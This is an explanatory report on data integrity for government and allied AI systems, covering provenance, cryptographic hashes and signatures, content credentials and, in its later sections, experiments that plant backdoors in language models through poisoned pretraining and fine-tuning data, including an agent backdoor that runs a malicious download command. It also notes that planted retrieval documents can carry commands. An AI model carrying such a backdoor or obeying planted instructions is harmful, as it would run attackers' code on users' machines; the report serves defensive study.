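# Data Integrity for AI Systems in Government and Among Allies

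## What data integrity means for an AI system

Data integrity is the degree to which people can trust data because they know its origin and history and can check that nobody has changed it unexpectedly. Banks and archives depended on it long before AI, but it matters more for AI systems because they learn their behaviour from data. To build a system that recognises warships, programmers assemble examples rather than write rules. A training procedure then adjusts the system until it reproduces the patterns in those examples, so anyone who can alter the examples can change how the system behaves.

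Data integrity matters to governments because they already use AI widely. US federal agencies have deployed more than 1,700 AI use cases, according to the Data Foundation's *Data Provenance in AI* (2025). *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a survey in which 64 percent of federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. According to figures it also cites, the potential value of the Department of Defense's AI contracts, as opposed to actual spending, grew from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023.

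### The definition and its two halves

The US intelligence community, the federal agencies that collect and analyse intelligence, has an agreed definition of data integrity. It appears in *The Intelligence Community Data Management Lexicon* (2022), a glossary of more than a hundred terms from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. *AI Data Security* (2025) then brought the definition into AI policy. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote this guidance with five other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, and they published it in May 2025.

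In the definition the guidance quotes, integrity is "the degree to which data can be trusted due to its provenance, pedigree, lineage" and its conformity with the rules on how it relates to other data. For data in transit, integrity depends on how far the data "has verifiably not been changed unexpectedly" by a person, program or device.

The first half is about origin and history. Provenance is the record of where data came from and who produced it; the lexicon adds who has had custody of it since. Lineage is the record of every step and change the data went through afterwards. Pedigree, a term less common outside intelligence work, is an assessment of the data's quality and the processing that produced it. The Data Foundation uses "provenance" to cover origin, transformation, ownership, access and use, while *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) separates lineage from provenance.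 Separating them is more useful because an agency can easily have one record and lack the other.

The second half is about change, and its meaning depends mostly on two adverbs. "Unexpectedly" leaves room for legitimate edits, such as cropping an image or correcting a label. "Verifiably" means that somebody must be able to show that a file is unaltered. The US Government Publishing Office does this for federal statutes. Its electronic copy of the U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions* carries an attestation that the document has not changed since the Office released it. A reader who accepts the attestation knows that she has the text the Office released, but she can't tell from it whether the Office released the right text.

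A hypothetical case shows that knowing where data came from is separate from knowing that it hasn't been changed. Two agencies of one government and an ally's navy pool one million ship images, each with a label such as "tanker", "frigate" or "trawler", to train a system that identifies ships from the air. Suppose the ally's images all arrive exactly as the ally sent them, but the ally bought 20,000 of them from a broker whose photographers nobody has vetted. Those 20,000 images were transferred intact, but their origin is unknown. Now suppose that one agency's own crews took all of its pictures and logged each flight, but the files then sat for a year on a server where forty contractors could overwrite them. The origin of these pictures is well documented, but nobody can show that the files are unchanged.

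### Integrity and its neighbours

The statute that contains the attestation also sets the three-part federal definition of information security. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction, and includes authenticity and nonrepudiation (an author cannot later deny having produced the data). Confidentiality means keeping data from people who have no right to see it. Availability means people who need the data can get it reliably and on time.

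A spy who copies the million ship images breaches confidentiality but not integrity. Changing two hundred labels without copying anything breaches only integrity. Protecting one property does not protect another and can even hide its loss. Schneier on Security's *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* points out that encrypting corrupted data just preserves the errors. Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity is neglected compared with availability and confidentiality. Outages cost companies revenue, so they have a market incentive to protect availability, and work on the theft of AI models has begun to address confidentiality, but the two find no comparable framework for integrity.

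Accuracy is harder to separate from integrity. The lexicon defines accuracy as how closely a value describes the real thing at a point in time. If an analyst honestly mistakes a tanker for a bulk carrier, the label is wrong even if its record is complete and it has not changed unexpectedly since. Data quality is broader still, covering accuracy, completeness, timeliness, consistency and relevance to a given use. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence lists integrity as one of nine dimensions of data quality. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), which draws on interviews with practitioners, concludes that no data is high quality in general, only fit for some purpose. The ship images, for example, might be very good for telling tankers from frigates but useless for estimating a vessel's speed.

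Definitions of integrity vary in scope. The essay on Schneier on Security extends integrity to accuracy and even respect for context, so an image generator that keeps depicting chief executives as white men counts as an integrity failure. The statute is much narrower and doesn't cover a source who lies from the start, because he has modified nothing and his lie is authentic in the sense that he wrote it. The intelligence community's definition can cover him because it makes trust depend on provenance. That definition seems better for AI, where so much of the data comes from strangers.

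### Four points of entry

Suppose the three partners build their ship identifier in the usual way. They take a general model that a commercial developer has already trained, train it further on the million images, connect it to a shipping register, and feed it pictures from patrol aircraft. Data enters this system at four points, and corrupted data has a different effect at each.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large body of data, much of it from the web. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that this stage is exposed to attack because developers collect data at this scale from a wide range of public sources. One pretrained model typically supports many applications, so a fault at this stage can spread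 to all of them. The NSA and its partners warn that inaccurate material can compromise any further model that relies on the pretrained one. The partners in the ship project inherit the effects of whatever data the developer used, and they probably cannot inspect that data.

Fine-tuning comes next. It trains the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset to shape its behaviour. The million ship images are used at this stage. Because the dataset is smaller and bears directly on the task, an attacker can target it more precisely. Organisations often gather fine-tuning data for language models from crowdworkers or open-source communities and find it hard to vet, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026). Two papers differ on how exposed this makes them, though both may be right. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) describes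 fine-tuning as arguably the more accessible target, whereas *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) notes that attackers could infiltrate outside contractors but that researchers have studied the practical feasibility less.

In retrieval, the system fetches documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model along with the question. This does not change the model itself, but even a sound model will repeat a falsehood if someone has falsified an entry in the shipping register. Vassilev and colleagues point out that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, so a planted document can also carry a command that the model follows. An attacker can also use retrieval to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation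 Models* (2026) describes work that did this by placing a very small number of poisoned entries in the database, without any training.

The last kind of data is live input, the picture or reading the system is judging at that moment. Corrupting it spoils only that judgement. Small changes to images have led vision systems to classify stop signs as speed limit signs, and a captain might try to mislead a system in a similar way by painting the ship.

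*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) sorts attacks by how long they last, classifying corruption during learning as persistent and a malicious instruction at the moment of use as transient. This division is right about the model but slightly understates the persistence of attacks through retrieval, because a planted document takes effect each time the system fetches it, until somebody deletes it. The entry points are also connected. The usual backdoor in an image classifier needs both poisoned training data and a trigger in the live input. Live input may also become training data later, if the partners save the aircraft's pictures and retrain on them.

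### Kinds of fault

Most bad data comes from honest error. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one company's software calculated thrust in pound-seconds and NASA's navigation software treated the figures as newton-seconds. In 2023 a corrupted database file led the Federal Aviation Administration to halt all departing flights in the United States. Schneier on Security lists both as integrity failures. In the ship dataset, honest error would include mistaken labels and duplicates. If the two agencies submit the same photographs, the model gives those ships too much weight.

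Stale data was once correct but no longer is. For example, a register may still show a ship's old name after a shipping line has sold it and the new owner has repainted it with a new one. The lexicon covers this under timeliness, which it divides into currency (whether the data is the latest version) and latency (how long after the event the data appeared).

Data drift, which is easy to confuse with staleness, is a change over time in the data a system receives, so that it no longer resembles the system's training data. Drift can occur even while all of the million labels remain correct. When shipyards launch a new class of frigate and the aircraft get new cameras, the model grows less accurate because the new images differ from its training examples. The NSA and its partners call drift natural and expected.

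The remaining two kinds are deliberate, and they differ in timing. Tampering after collection means somebody changes data an agency already holds, for example by relabelling frigates on the server, which breaks the second half of the definition. Poisoning at the source means the data was false before anyone collected it, as when an adversary sells doctored photographs to the ally's broker. Security researchers call both "data poisoning" when the target is training data, because in either case the attacker inserts or alters examples to change what the model learns. The timing still matters to a defender, because comparing the data with an earlier copy will expose tampering, but data poisoned at the source has no clean earlier copy.

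The NSA and its partners offer a rule of thumb for telling drift from an attack. Gradual changes in performance suggest drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones suggest an attack. The rule catches clumsy attackers, but it can mistake drift for an attack. One of the guidance's own examples of drift is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which is an abrupt change. The rule can also miss careful attackers, because a backdoored model performs normally until it meets its trigger, which leaves the operator no change to notice.

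### Why trustworthy AI depends on it

A fault in the data is hard to find later because training treats true and false labels alike. The procedure shows the model a ship image, measures how far its answer is from the label, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to minimize the average error over the whole set. Each of the million images counts equally in that average, whether its label is true or false. If all 500 images of one class of frigate are labeled "trawler", the weights that best fit the data will make the model classify that frigate as a trawler.

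If a programmer had written the identifier as a list of rules, a reviewer could look for the line that mentions the frigate. A trained model contains no such line. Banerjee and Aarne's central argument is that security tools can flag a modification to code, but poisoned examples become part of the model's learned behaviour and leave no obvious trace.

Testing may not reveal the false labels either. If the partners set aside some of the million images as a test, those images carry the same false labels, so the test counts "trawler" as the correct answer for the frigate. *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (2026), a systematic review, makes the same point about monitoring a system in use, where a fault at the source can become part of the baseline against which the monitor compares everything else. Independent reference data may expose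 such errors, if it is available.

Trustworthy AI requires sound data, but according to the review, sound data does not guarantee a trustworthy system. A model with flawless training data can still be the wrong tool for the job. Not every bad label matters, because random mistakes tend to cancel out over many examples, but errors that all skew the data in the same direction do not, and an adversary would choose to introduce errors of that kind.

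### Who holds the data

No single party holds all the data behind a system like the ship identifier. The commercial developer has the pretraining data. The two agencies and the ally each hold their own images, a contractor may have done the labelling, and another company runs the shipping register. Vassilev and colleagues note that this is especially common with generative AI, where different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application.

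The intelligence agencies' lexicon addresses part of the problem. It separates the originating element, which is legally responsible for information, from the data custodian, which may store, tag and process it on the originator's behalf, and it drops the term "data owner". These roles work between agencies that accept the same rules, but a commercial developer isn't bound by them. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) notes that a model, unlike ordinary software components, encodes statistical properties of its training data, so a buyer has reason to want the model's history. The May 2025 guidance would have developers vouch for that data, which leaves the buyer relying on their word and any evidence they supply.

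Several kinds of evidence help show whether data can stay trustworthy when so many parties handle it. A mathematical guarantee is certain if its assumptions hold. Controlled experiments can show that an attack or defence works on particular models, and measurements of the open web can show how much corrupted data it contains. Audits and case reports record what went wrong in particular institutions. Working exchange systems show which ways of sharing data can run in practice, while exercises show which can run under staged conditions. Arguments about conflict explain why an adversary would attack data, which is weaker than evidence that one has done so.

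## What hashes, signatures and provenance records can prove

Cryptography gives firm guarantees about one part of integrity, whether data has changed. It can show that the million ship images in a training run are the ones the partners approved a year earlier, and whose key signed the approval. It can only preserve what somebody chose to record about the other part, where the images came from.

### How a hash detects a change

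A cryptographic hash is a short fixed-length code that a published formula computes from data. SHA-256, a widely used formula, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Before the ally's navy sends an image, it computes the image's hash and sends that to the receiving agency separately. The agency computes the hash of the image it receives and compares it with the one the navy sent. If even one pixel differs, about half the bits of the hash will differ.

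There are more possible files than hashes, so some different files must share a hash, but finding two that do is extremely hard. An attacker who wants to doctor an existing image and keep its hash would need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. If he can choose both files, he needs about 2¹²⁸, which is still far beyond any computer. This easier attack matters for bought data because a dishonest seller can make both files. Researchers broke MD5, an older formula, this way. If the ally still used MD5, its broker could submit a harmless photograph for inspection and then deliver a doctored one with the same hash.

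A hash depends on every byte of the file, so saving a photograph again at slightly lower quality changes the hash completely, even if nobody can see the difference in the image. The check also works only if the stored hash has not been changed. Any of the forty contractors who can overwrite an image on the server might replace its stored hash at the same time, and the two would match.

### How a signature binds data to a key holder

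A digital signature closes that gap. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, one secret and one public. She hashes the image and combines the hash with her secret key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the image and the key. If a contractor alters the image, the old signature no longer matches, and he cannot make a valid new one without her secret key.

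Checking a signature mathematically can show which key was used to sign an image, but people have to establish who holds that key. A certificate authority does this by issuing a signed certificate that names the holder. If the key leaks, the authority revokes the certificate, but this helps only if the people checking signatures also check for revocations.

Dates need separate protection because a signer can set her clock to any date. To create a trusted timestamp, a third party signs the hash together with the time. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Public content provenance for organizations*, written with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares such third parties to notaries. It warns that organisations are unlikely to gain much trust by signing their own provenance records.

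### One signature for a million images

A Merkle tree needs only one signature for a dataset of a million images. Signing each image separately would take a million signatures, and none of them would show that an image belongs to a particular release of the dataset.

The partners first hash each of the million records, which each consist of an image and its label. They join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, which leaves 500,000. They repeat this until only one hash, the root, remains. For four records with hashes h₁ to h₄, the root is H(H(h₁‖h₂)‖H(h₃‖h₄)), where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining end to end. A million records take 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The partners then sign the root.

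Suppose an auditor has a record, consisting of an image and its label, and the signed root, and wants to know whether the record was in the dataset. The custodian sends her 20 hashes, one for each level of the tree. She hashes the record, joins the result to the first of the 20 and hashes again, then repeats this with each remaining hash. If she ends with the signed root, the record was in the dataset. The proof takes 20 × 32 = 640 bytes, whereas a list of all the hashes would take 32 megabytes. Even with a billion records, the proof would need only 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

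The tree also helps locate damage. If the recomputed root no longer matches, the custodian can compare the new tree with a saved copy from the top down, following the branch that differs to reach an altered image in 20 steps.

### How a log exposes rewriting

A signed root fixes one version of the dataset. To track changes between versions, the partners can keep an append-only log in which each entry contains the hash of the previous entry. Suppose entry 500 records that somebody removed 200 images, and an administrator wants to hide this. If he edits entry 500, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 501. Correcting entry 501 breaks the link to entry 502, and so on to the end of the log.

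An administrator who controls the whole log and its signing key could rewrite the log and recalculate every hash in seconds, but he couldn't change the copies of last night's final hash that the ally and an outside auditor had saved. Other parties can therefore detect rewriting only if they keep such copies. They also need to compare their copies with each other, because the administrator might show each party a different log. Large logs use Merkle trees, which let the operator prove with a few dozen hashes that today's log begins with yesterday's, unchanged.

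The NSA (2025) and its partners recommend a signed, "immutable, append-only ledger" so that no single entity can alter data undetected. "Immutable" is a little too strong, because the ledger reveals a rewrite but does not prevent one. The agencies accept that an owner may need to delete old material. The ledger can allow for this by holding only hashes, with the images stored elsewhere, so that deleting an image still leaves a record that it existed.

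### One image from camera to model

Under the basic signing rules in the same guidance, the original data is signed, whoever changes it signs the revision, and the database stores each lasting change, such as a crop, as a new entry. The table applies these rules to one photograph of a frigate and extends them to the finished model.

| Step | What the signature covers | Who signs | If the check fails |
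|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Hash of the original picture, with time and flight number | The camera or the crew's unit, with its own key | The agency discards the file and asks for another copy |
| Cropping | Hashes of the original and the crop, with the crop's coordinates | The technician who cropped it | The custodian goes back to the original and crops again |
| Labelling | Hash of the crop, with the label "frigate" | The labeller | A second labeller starts afresh |
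| Dataset release | Merkle root of all one million records | An official from each partner | Nobody trains on the release |
| Training run | Dataset root, with hashes of the starting model, the code and the finished weights | The operator of the training system | The operator aborts the run and audits the database |
| Deployment | Hashes of all the model's files | The official who approves the model | The aircraft's computer does not load it |

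The crop needs its own signature because it is a new file with a new hash, which the camera's signature does not cover. An auditor can check this step completely by cropping the original at the recorded coordinates and comparing hashes. She can't recompute a human judgement, so the labeller's signature shows her only whose key signed the label "frigate".

The guidance calls for aborting the run and auditing the database if the database's certificate fails its check at the start of training. That seems right for a military system, but it can also stop training when there has been no attack. For example, a server that recompresses pictures to save space would break every signature in the set, and auditors would have to establish that this was the cause before training could resume.

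### Signed models and training records

A trained model is a set of files that hold its weights, so its maker can hash each file and sign the list of hashes. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released version 1.0 of a tool for doing this in April 2025. A buyer who checks the signature knows that nobody has swapped or altered the model since its maker signed it. The check can't detect a backdoor that the model acquired in training, because the backdoor would already have been in the files when the maker signed them.

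A training record, like the one in the table, links the model to its data. It is probably most useful for recalls. If investigators find that the broker's images were poisoned, the partners can search the records for every model whose dataset contained them and withdraw those models.

A training record is weaker proof. It shows only that the operator claims to have used a certain dataset, and an operator who used another one could sign a false record. Repeating the training is not an easy way to check the claim. Processors working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, so even an honest repeat can produce weights with a different hash. A secure enclave, a protected part of a processor, can sign a report of the code it ran. This reduces the need to trust the operator but requires trust in the chip's maker. The ship identifier's training record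 also gives only a hash for the commercial developer's general model and does not cover that model's pretraining data.

### Why long-lived data needs different signatures

The most common signatures today are safe because no ordinary computer can work out the secret key from the public one in a useful amount of time. A sufficiently large quantum computer could, and its owner could then sign doctored images with somebody else's key and backdate them. Hashes are much less vulnerable. The best known general quantum search would cut the work of matching a given SHA-256 hash from about 2²⁵⁶ steps to about 2¹²⁸, which is still infeasible. A Merkle tree built today would therefore still reveal changes to the data under its root, but an attacker could forge the signature on that root.

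The NSA and its partners ask for quantum-resistant signatures on training and fine-tuning data because some of it may stay in use for decades. A frigate may serve for thirty years, for example, and images that the partners sign in 2026 may still train models in 2045. Quantum resistance matters little for data that an agency will delete next year. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published two standards for quantum-resistant signatures, FIPS 204 and FIPS 205, in August 2024.

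The smallest quantum-resistant signature under FIPS 204 takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older type, so signing a million images separately would add about 2.4 gigabytes. Signing only the Merkle root avoids nearly all of this extra data. For older datasets, the partners can obtain a new quantum-resistant timestamp on the old root while the original signature is still secure.

### Content credentials

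Content credentials are signed metadata attached to a media file that records its origin and edits. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, produces the specification. A camera or editing program writes a manifest, which is a list of statements about how the file was made, adds a hash of the content, and signs both. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) compares the result to a tamper-evident packet that travels with the file. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to write credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

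NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), written with the Australian, Canadian and British cyber agencies, urges governments and companies that supply satellite images to consider using content credentials. It also proposes them for public data collections so that developers can see which samples came from an AI model, because models trained on the output of earlier models can degrade over generations. The first practical step it recommends is for organisations to stop their own systems from stripping metadata as files move through them, which the agencies admit may be hard. Networks with no internet connection can still check credentials if staff copy in the necessary certificates.

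The agencies add that missing credentials should not automatically make a file less trustworthy, since its creator may have withheld the information for privacy or lacked the equipment. That caution is sound, because screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes also remove credentials.

In October 2025 Washington Post reporters made a clip with OpenAI's video generator Sora, confirmed that it carried provenance credentials and posted it on eight platforms (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*). They tested only one clip, but all eight platforms removed its credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was altered or synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open.

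Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, measured whether platforms showed users a label, which they can do even if they then discard the metadata. In its first audit, also in October 2025, five platforms correctly labelled 169 of 516 posts containing AI images or video. In a second audit of more than 200 files in March 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Incompatible formats caused some of the failures. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, pointed out that OpenAI and Google wrote their credentials to different versions of the specification, and that Pinterest recognised only OpenAI's.

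Credentials are also rare on the open web. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports a crawl, mostly of news sites, that had checked 6,845 images by July 2026. The crawl found credentials on 15, or 0.22 percent, and four of those were on IPTC's own site. No camera maker was among the signers. Thirteen of the 15 passed validation, one had changed after signing and one had an expired certificate. The crawl could not show how many of the other images had carried credentials and lost them.

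These are problems for a developer who gathers pictures from the web. They matter less to the ship project, because the two agencies and the navy can choose software that preserves metadata.

Credentials can also be recovered after someone strips them from a picture. In the durable version that the NSA and its partners favour, the creator hides a watermark in the picture and keeps a fingerprint, a code that still matches the picture after small changes. Either can lead back to a stored copy of the credentials. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a study by C2PA co-founder Microsoft, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) conclude that a watermark linked to a securely signed manifest can support high-confidence results, but that fingerprints cannot. They also find that credentials added by a conventional offline camera cannot support high confidence, and recommend building secure enclaves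 into the camera. A patrol aircraft's camera may well be offline when it takes pictures, so the ship project would probably need such hardware.

The specification itself has weaknesses. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) used formal methods to check the protocol mathematically and tested the software that validates credentials. They found that an attacker can replace the trusted timestamp without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. The specification also lets a device leave parts of a file outside the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro left the location unsigned, and when the team changed it to a false one, a validator still accepted the file. That flaw would be serious for ship images, where the location may be what an analyst most needs.

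The team also found an image from an Arizona state pilot that passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Version 2.3 of the specification adopted some of the team's suggestions, but version 2.4, published in April 2026, addressed none of the remaining concerns. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on credentials yet for legal evidence and other high-stakes uses. One of them works at the NSA, which fifteen months earlier had urged organisations to start preparing for credentials. The two positions are compatible if an agency treats credentials as one source of evidence among several.

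### Standards for datasets and components

C2PA's format describes single files. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published provenance standards for whole datasets in 2024, covering a dataset's source, how it was created and what uses are allowed. Two formats for listing software components now also cover AI. CycloneDX added machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX, a Linux Foundation format, added profiles for AI systems and datasets in 2024. A supplier can use either to list a model, its training data and its software libraries, with hashes. A buyer can use the hashes to confirm that a listed dataset has not changed, but cannot tell from the list whether the supplier left a dataset out.

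There is little public evidence of adoption. In September 2025 the Data Foundation called the lack of comprehensive data provenance frameworks in the United States a critical governance gap, though this is an advocate's judgement rather than a count. *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Murray and Sternfeld, 2026) describes a group of US government bodies, libraries, archives and museums that was still raising awareness and collecting use cases for credentials in April 2026. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026 (C2PA, 2026), but membership is a weak sign of use. Google and Meta already sat on the committee when The Washington Post found that their platforms were removing credentials.

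### What a valid signature leaves open

Suppose the broker doctored 300 of the 20,000 photographs he sold to the ally, and the navy signed them in good faith. Every hash matches, the Merkle tree includes the photographs and the log shows an unbroken history. All the checks in the table succeed, but the model still learns from false pictures. The signature proves that the navy's key approved those exact bytes, but does not prove that the photographs are accurate. Cryptographic checks also cannot reveal events that nobody recorded, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out, and nobody recorded the broker's editing.

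A signer can also lie. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that a manifest naming a human author can be valid even if an AI model made the picture. If the picture also carries an AI generator's watermark, the contradiction gives a reviewer a reason to investigate. Without an independent clue like this, the signature shows only which key signed the claim.

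A stolen key is harder to deal with, because a thief who has the labeller's key can label every frigate "trawler" and sign the labels, and no calculation can tell his signatures from hers. Timestamps and logs limit the damage if the partners know when the theft happened, since they can keep the labels she signed before it and recheck the rest. If they don't know, they have to recheck everything signed since the last date they are sure only she had the key.

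A faulty device can have the same effect without any theft. The photographer Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III camera could be made to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. When Golaszewski and colleagues checked such an image months later, Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid. Another reported it as invalid, but neither indicated that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

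## Experiments that poison a model on purpose

If the broker's doctored photographs pass every signature check, they will reach the training run. The partners can't learn from these checks how many such photographs it takes to change what the ship identifier does. Researchers study this by poisoning models themselves. They train several models in the same way, except that they add poisoned examples to the data of some, and compare how the models behave. If nothing else differs, the poison must have caused any difference larger than chance would produce. Researchers also vary the number of poisoned examples to find how many an attack needs. Most of the recent experiments use language models, so their figures do not carry over directly to a system that classifies ships.

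### The 250-document result

Researchers used to describe the dose of poisoned data as a share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang et al., 2024) assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1 percent of it. If an attack requires a fixed share, larger models look harder to poison because developers train them on more data. A common rule is to train on 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each parameter, or weight, in the model. By that rule, a model with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion tokens, and an attacker would have to supply 260 million of them to control 0.1 percent.

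In October 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute challenged this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of data, which made eight combinations of model size and data volume. For each combination they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training data, and they trained each version three times with different random seeds.

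The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model learns to follow instructions.

The researchers measured how far the text broke down by its perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. If a model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A perplexity of 50 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 equally likely ones. Each model continued 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text had noticeably broken down and the attack counted as a success.

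The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. By the end of training with 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

Poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035 percent of the 12 billion tokens that a 600-million-parameter model would normally get, and 0.00016 percent of the 260 billion for the largest model. The attack worked about equally well on both, although the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model. For that model, the attacker needed roughly 600 times fewer tokens than the old 0.1 percent assumption implies.

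The "near" in "near-constant" is needed because the researchers tried only three doses. The threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 250 documents, and it might drift within that range as models grow. A large drift seems unlikely because, with 500 documents, the backdoor appeared at about the same stage of training in every size of model.

### Other behaviours, and how they fade

Making a model produce gibberish is a crude goal, since the model only has to break down. Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, which requires it to keep writing sensible text. To avoid the cost of full training, they resumed training from a saved copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 percent, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the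 model was trained on.

Training procedures handle data in batches and adjust the model's weights once per batch. When many of the poisoned examples fell into the same batch, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total. The researchers suspect that a model has to go through a certain number of separate adjustments before it learns the backdoor.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. An equation they fitted to the results gives the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model behaves as the attacker wanted:

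ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples in it. By this equation, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 to reach a success rate of 80 percent, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. According to the paper, other equations could fit the same results, so the exact figures matter less than how slowly the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the size of the dataset.

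OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples before it answered in German more than 80 percent of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, had a much stronger effect than dataset size. Twenty examples were enough at the highest setting, while the lowest required 90.

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In Pythia, the success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 more steps of clean pretraining, and how fast it fell depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. In Llama, the success rate of a backdoor planted at the start of fine-tuning fell almost to zero after training on 100,000 clean examples.

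The researchers also simulated alignment, the stage in which a developer trains a model to behave acceptably. They trained the poisoned models on examples of German questions answered in English. A hundred examples cut the attack's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 percent, and 2,000 cut it nearly to zero in Pythia. This test favoured the defender because the examples targeted the behaviour the attacker had planted, which a real developer usually wouldn't know.

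### A backdoor that runs commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor from pretraining could survive realistic later training and whether it could do anything worse than spoil text. Souly and colleagues had shown neither. Hu, Hu and colleagues built agents, which are models whose output a computer executes as commands. They planted a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it, which would let the attacker do almost anything on the user's machine.

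The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 percent was poisoned. The poisoned portion comes to about 500,000 documents at the ratio the paper gives for its smaller doses. All later training used clean data. The models learned first from worked examples, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by trial and error on command-line tasks.

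The experiment compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which a victim's own computer might supply. The experiment also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some showed conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. Others stated the connection between trigger and command as fact, in ordinary prose.

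With prose documents and the file-path trigger, the largest model issued the malicious command on 92.7 percent of test prompts at the end of training. The rate was 92.0 percent after the first clean stage, so the later stages did nothing to remove the backdoor. A prompt counts toward the 92.7 percent if the command appears in any of 32 attempts. On a single attempt, the rate was 50.9 percent. Hu and colleagues defend the higher figure by arguing that a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The higher figure is fair for judging the danger, but the single-attempt rate is better for comparing with other experiments.

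The other versions of the attack were much weaker. Prose documents with the rare string produced the command on 1.8 percent of prompts in one attempt and 10.5 percent in 32 attempts. Documents written as conversations produced it on at most 3.2 percent at the end of training. The same dose therefore gave results from zero to 93 percent, depending on the trigger and the document format.

The controls are strong evidence that the poison caused the behaviour. Models trained without poison never issued the command. After the clean stages, the poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06 percent of responses to prompts without the trigger. They also did as well as the clean models on general tests, averaging 58.5 percent against 58.3 at the largest size.

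The backdoor may have survived, unlike the behaviour planted in the simulated alignment experiment, because the later training differed. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training taught their agents to use tools without correcting the false belief about the trigger. The simulated alignment experiment used German questions with English answers, which corrected the planted behaviour.

Harmful actions also look much harder to plant than gibberish. Hu and colleagues trained five models, across all three sizes, with 250 poisoned documents each, and none issued the command after the clean stages. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model issued it on 1.4 percent of prompts, and with 50,000 it did so on 0.8 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, and the smaller dose produced the higher rate, which suggests that much of the difference is noise.

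*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) had cautioned that the gibberish result did not prove 250 documents could install a complex data-stealing behaviour. The new results support that caution for small models. Even the successful attack planted only a fixed command. No such experiment has yet shown that poisoned pretraining data can make a coding agent write subtle flaws suited to each program it edits, which would be harder to notice than a fixed command.

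### False medical facts

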